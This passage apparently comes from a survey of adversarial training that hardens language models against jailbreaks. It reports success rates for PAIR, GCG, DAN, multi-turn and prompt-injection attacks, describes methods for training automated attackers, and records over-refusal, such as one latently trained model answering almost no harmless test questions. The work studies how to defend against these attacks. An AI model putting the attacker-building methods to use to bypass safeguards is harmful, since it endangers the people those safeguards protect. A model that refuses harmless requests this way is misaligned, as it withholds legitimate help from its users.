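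The next table gives attack success rates for two open models. DAN is a set of hand-written jailbreaks. PAIR uses a language model to repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target's replies. The first two attacks are fixed sets of prompts, while PAIR and GCG were run from scratch on each trained model.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
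| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

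AdvGame does far better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, which writes readable prompts like those of the learned attacker. The two do about equally well against GCG, which still succeeds on about a quarter of requests. The KL penalty keeps unreadable strings like GCG's out of training, and Paulus and colleagues say they targeted only natural-language attacks.

The learned attacker accounts for only part of AdvGame's advantage. When the researchers trained the attacker only to produce the right format, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6% instead of 8.5%, and on HarmBench it barely changed (5.1% instead of 4.7%). Replacing the judge's comparisons with scores raised the WildJailbreak figure to 30.8%. It rose to 49.5% when the training texts came from the latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones. The judge's quality and the stability of training therefore mattered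 more than the attacker's skill.

### Needless refusals

The last column of the table shows that a model trained for robustness can answer fewer harmless prompts. After AdvGame, the Llama model refused or failed to answer 30% of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 1% before. XSTest, another common test, uses plain questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On its harmless questions, the same model improved from 84.4% to 88.0%. The model may have learnt to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm, which XSTest would not reveal.

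The drop in how often models answer harmless prompts varies between models and training runs. Liu and colleagues' Llama model answered only 52.8% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts after self-play without private reasoning, but 93.6% after their full method. Paulus and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the published code but measured 72.8%. The drop was much smaller for the Qwen models in both papers.

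Training against a stronger attacker can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B defender against attackers of two sizes. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 21.2% of the time after training with the larger attacker and 31.7% with the smaller one, but the defender answered 88.8% of harmless prompts with the larger attacker and 95.6% with the smaller one. The original model had answered 99.2%.

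### Keeping the attacker strong and varied

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing a model's safety training was not enough to make it a good attacker. One such model succeeded on 55% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns. A model of the same size trained to attack succeeded on 91%, and on 82% to 89% against three models it had not trained against.

Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), explains why a weak attacker is a problem. It samples several attempts at the same request and compares each reward $r_i$ with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

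$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If every attempt fails equally badly, all the rewards are the same and neither side learns anything. Early in training, resisting weak attacks is easier than finding good ones, so the defender soon wins nearly every game. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. After training, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 32.1% of the time on average without this head start and 21.8% with it. The difference is uncertain, because they ran each version only three times and the results without the head start varied by 17 points.

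GRPO also made the attacker settle on a narrow set of disguises. Two techniques that encourage varied token choices did not solve this, because an attacker can change its wording and still use the same disguise. To get variety in a different way, *CHASE* (2026) trains the attacker without any existing jailbreaks to imitate, so it has to discover its own.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, reward variety of strategy directly. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack, which gives 120 cells, and keep an archive of successful attacks. A new attack earns

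$$R_{\text{div}} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\text{increase in the archive's entropy}}{\text{largest increase that one attack could give}}\Big)$$

Entropy is highest when the attacks are spread evenly over the cells. Suppose there are three cells, and the archive holds four attacks in the first, two in the second and none in the third. The reward is 1 for a new attack in the third cell, about 0.15 for one in the second and 0 for one in the first. A single attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive, so dividing by the largest possible increase keeps the reward useful as the archive grows.

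The archive also guards against forgetting, where a defender that has adapted to new attacks becomes vulnerable to old ones again. It records how often each attack has worked, gives less weight to older results, and mixes dangerous or insufficiently tested attacks into the defender's training.

Yu and colleagues compared their attacker, DACE, with one from MAGIC, an earlier method that trains two separate models. Between steps 150 and 300 of training, MAGIC's average success rate against four unfamiliar models fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, below an untrained attacker's 33.5%, while DACE's rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. An attacker that adapts too closely to one defender can therefore become much less effective against others.

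The evidence on variety is mixed. Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the cells and MAGIC's 46%, but their entropies were 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. DACE therefore used many of its extra cells only rarely. DACE's attacker also labels its own strategy, whereas MAGIC's attacks were classified afterwards.

### Attacks on embeddings and activations

Another group of methods attacks the numbers inside the model, which can change by small amounts, so the attacker can again use a norm and a gradient. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each later layer computes further lists called activations. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training perturbs the activations.

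*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical latent set-up. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmless reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the attacked layer and $g_\theta$ the part after it, training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

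The attacker makes the harmless reply less likely and the harmful one more likely, and the defender does the opposite. The attacker solves the inner problem with 16 steps of PGD, without generating text or querying a judge. This is the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, applied to the network's intermediate activations.

Being robust inside this ball is different from being robust to jailbreaks. A permitted change may produce activations that no text could cause, and a rewritten prompt may move the activations much further than the limit allows. The ball may also contain the activations of harmless requests, in which case training would teach the model to refuse those too.

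Liu and colleagues tested a latent method called LLM-LAT. It almost eliminated harmful replies, but the models also stopped answering many of XSTest's harmless questions.

| Harmless XSTest questions answered | Original | LLM-LAT | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.4% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 55.2% | 96.4% |

A model that refuses nearly everything is trivially safe, just as a classifier that gives every image the same label is trivially robust. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence on whether latent training can teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A smaller budget or more harmless training data might give a better balance.

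Training on embeddings has had mixed results. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits CAT, a 2024 method, with making adversarial training of language models much more efficient. A successor, MixAT, adds some attacks made of real tokens and takes about as long to run as CAT. The 2026 paper's method gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Like the method of Sinha and colleagues, it trains for a worst-case distribution, but it forms that distribution by reweighting the attacked examples rather than moving them.

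Some theoretical work also addresses why adversarial training on embeddings can protect against text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified linear model trained against embedding changes of limited size, and analyses its robustness to attacks that alter the last part of the input. Real language models are far from linear, so the analysis can only suggest why the method works.

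The clearest negative result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. *SecPO* (2026) compared six versions of embedding training on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary training on a fixed set of text injections. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on the fixed set, and between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after embedding training, depending on the version. The researchers returned to text attacks, partly because real attackers can supply only text.

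During training, the search for new text injections rarely succeeded after step 30. This shows that the model learnt to resist that search, but a different one might still succeed.

The main argument for working inside the model is still that it takes less computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation further by training only a small set of added weights. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) learns internal changes that turn refusals into compliance across many harmful requests at once. Like a learned attacker for images, such a change replaces a separate search for each input.

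### Attacks that were not part of training

Many published defences for language models have failed under adaptive evaluation, as they did for image classifiers. It is therefore more useful to test a co-trained defender against attackers not used in its training. The table gives the success rates of several automated attacks on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge for the first three. Yu and colleagues tested DACE themselves and took the other figures from the MAGIC paper. AutoDAN-Turbo searches for jailbreak strategies. X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack, spreads a request over a conversation and counts as successful if any of ten plans works.

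| Training | PAIR | GCG | AutoDAN-Turbo | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 43.9% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 22.5% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 25.3% | 11.3% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 17.8% | 10.3% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

Training against a learned attacker helps against every attack in the table, but it helps much less against conversational attacks, which DACE's attacker never used in training. DACE's lead over MAGIC on these attacks is ten requests out of 158, so it could partly be chance. Only 37.5% of individual plans succeeded against DACE, but an attacker who can try all ten plans for a request gets a harmful reply to four requests in five.

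Resistance to prompts written by people is uneven. By the annotators' count, MART roughly halved the unsafe answers to human-written prompts. AdvGame cut the success rate of the DAN jailbreaks from 36.3% to 10.3% on Qwen but only from 49.3% to 42.0% on Llama, although the trained Llama model had success rates below 10% on WildJailbreak and PAIR. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender also did worst on DAN, where 24.0% of attacks still succeeded, and they suspect this was because their attacker used a narrow range of disguises. All these prompts were written before the defenders were trained, so a human red-teamer who could read the model's replies and adjust would probably succeed more often.
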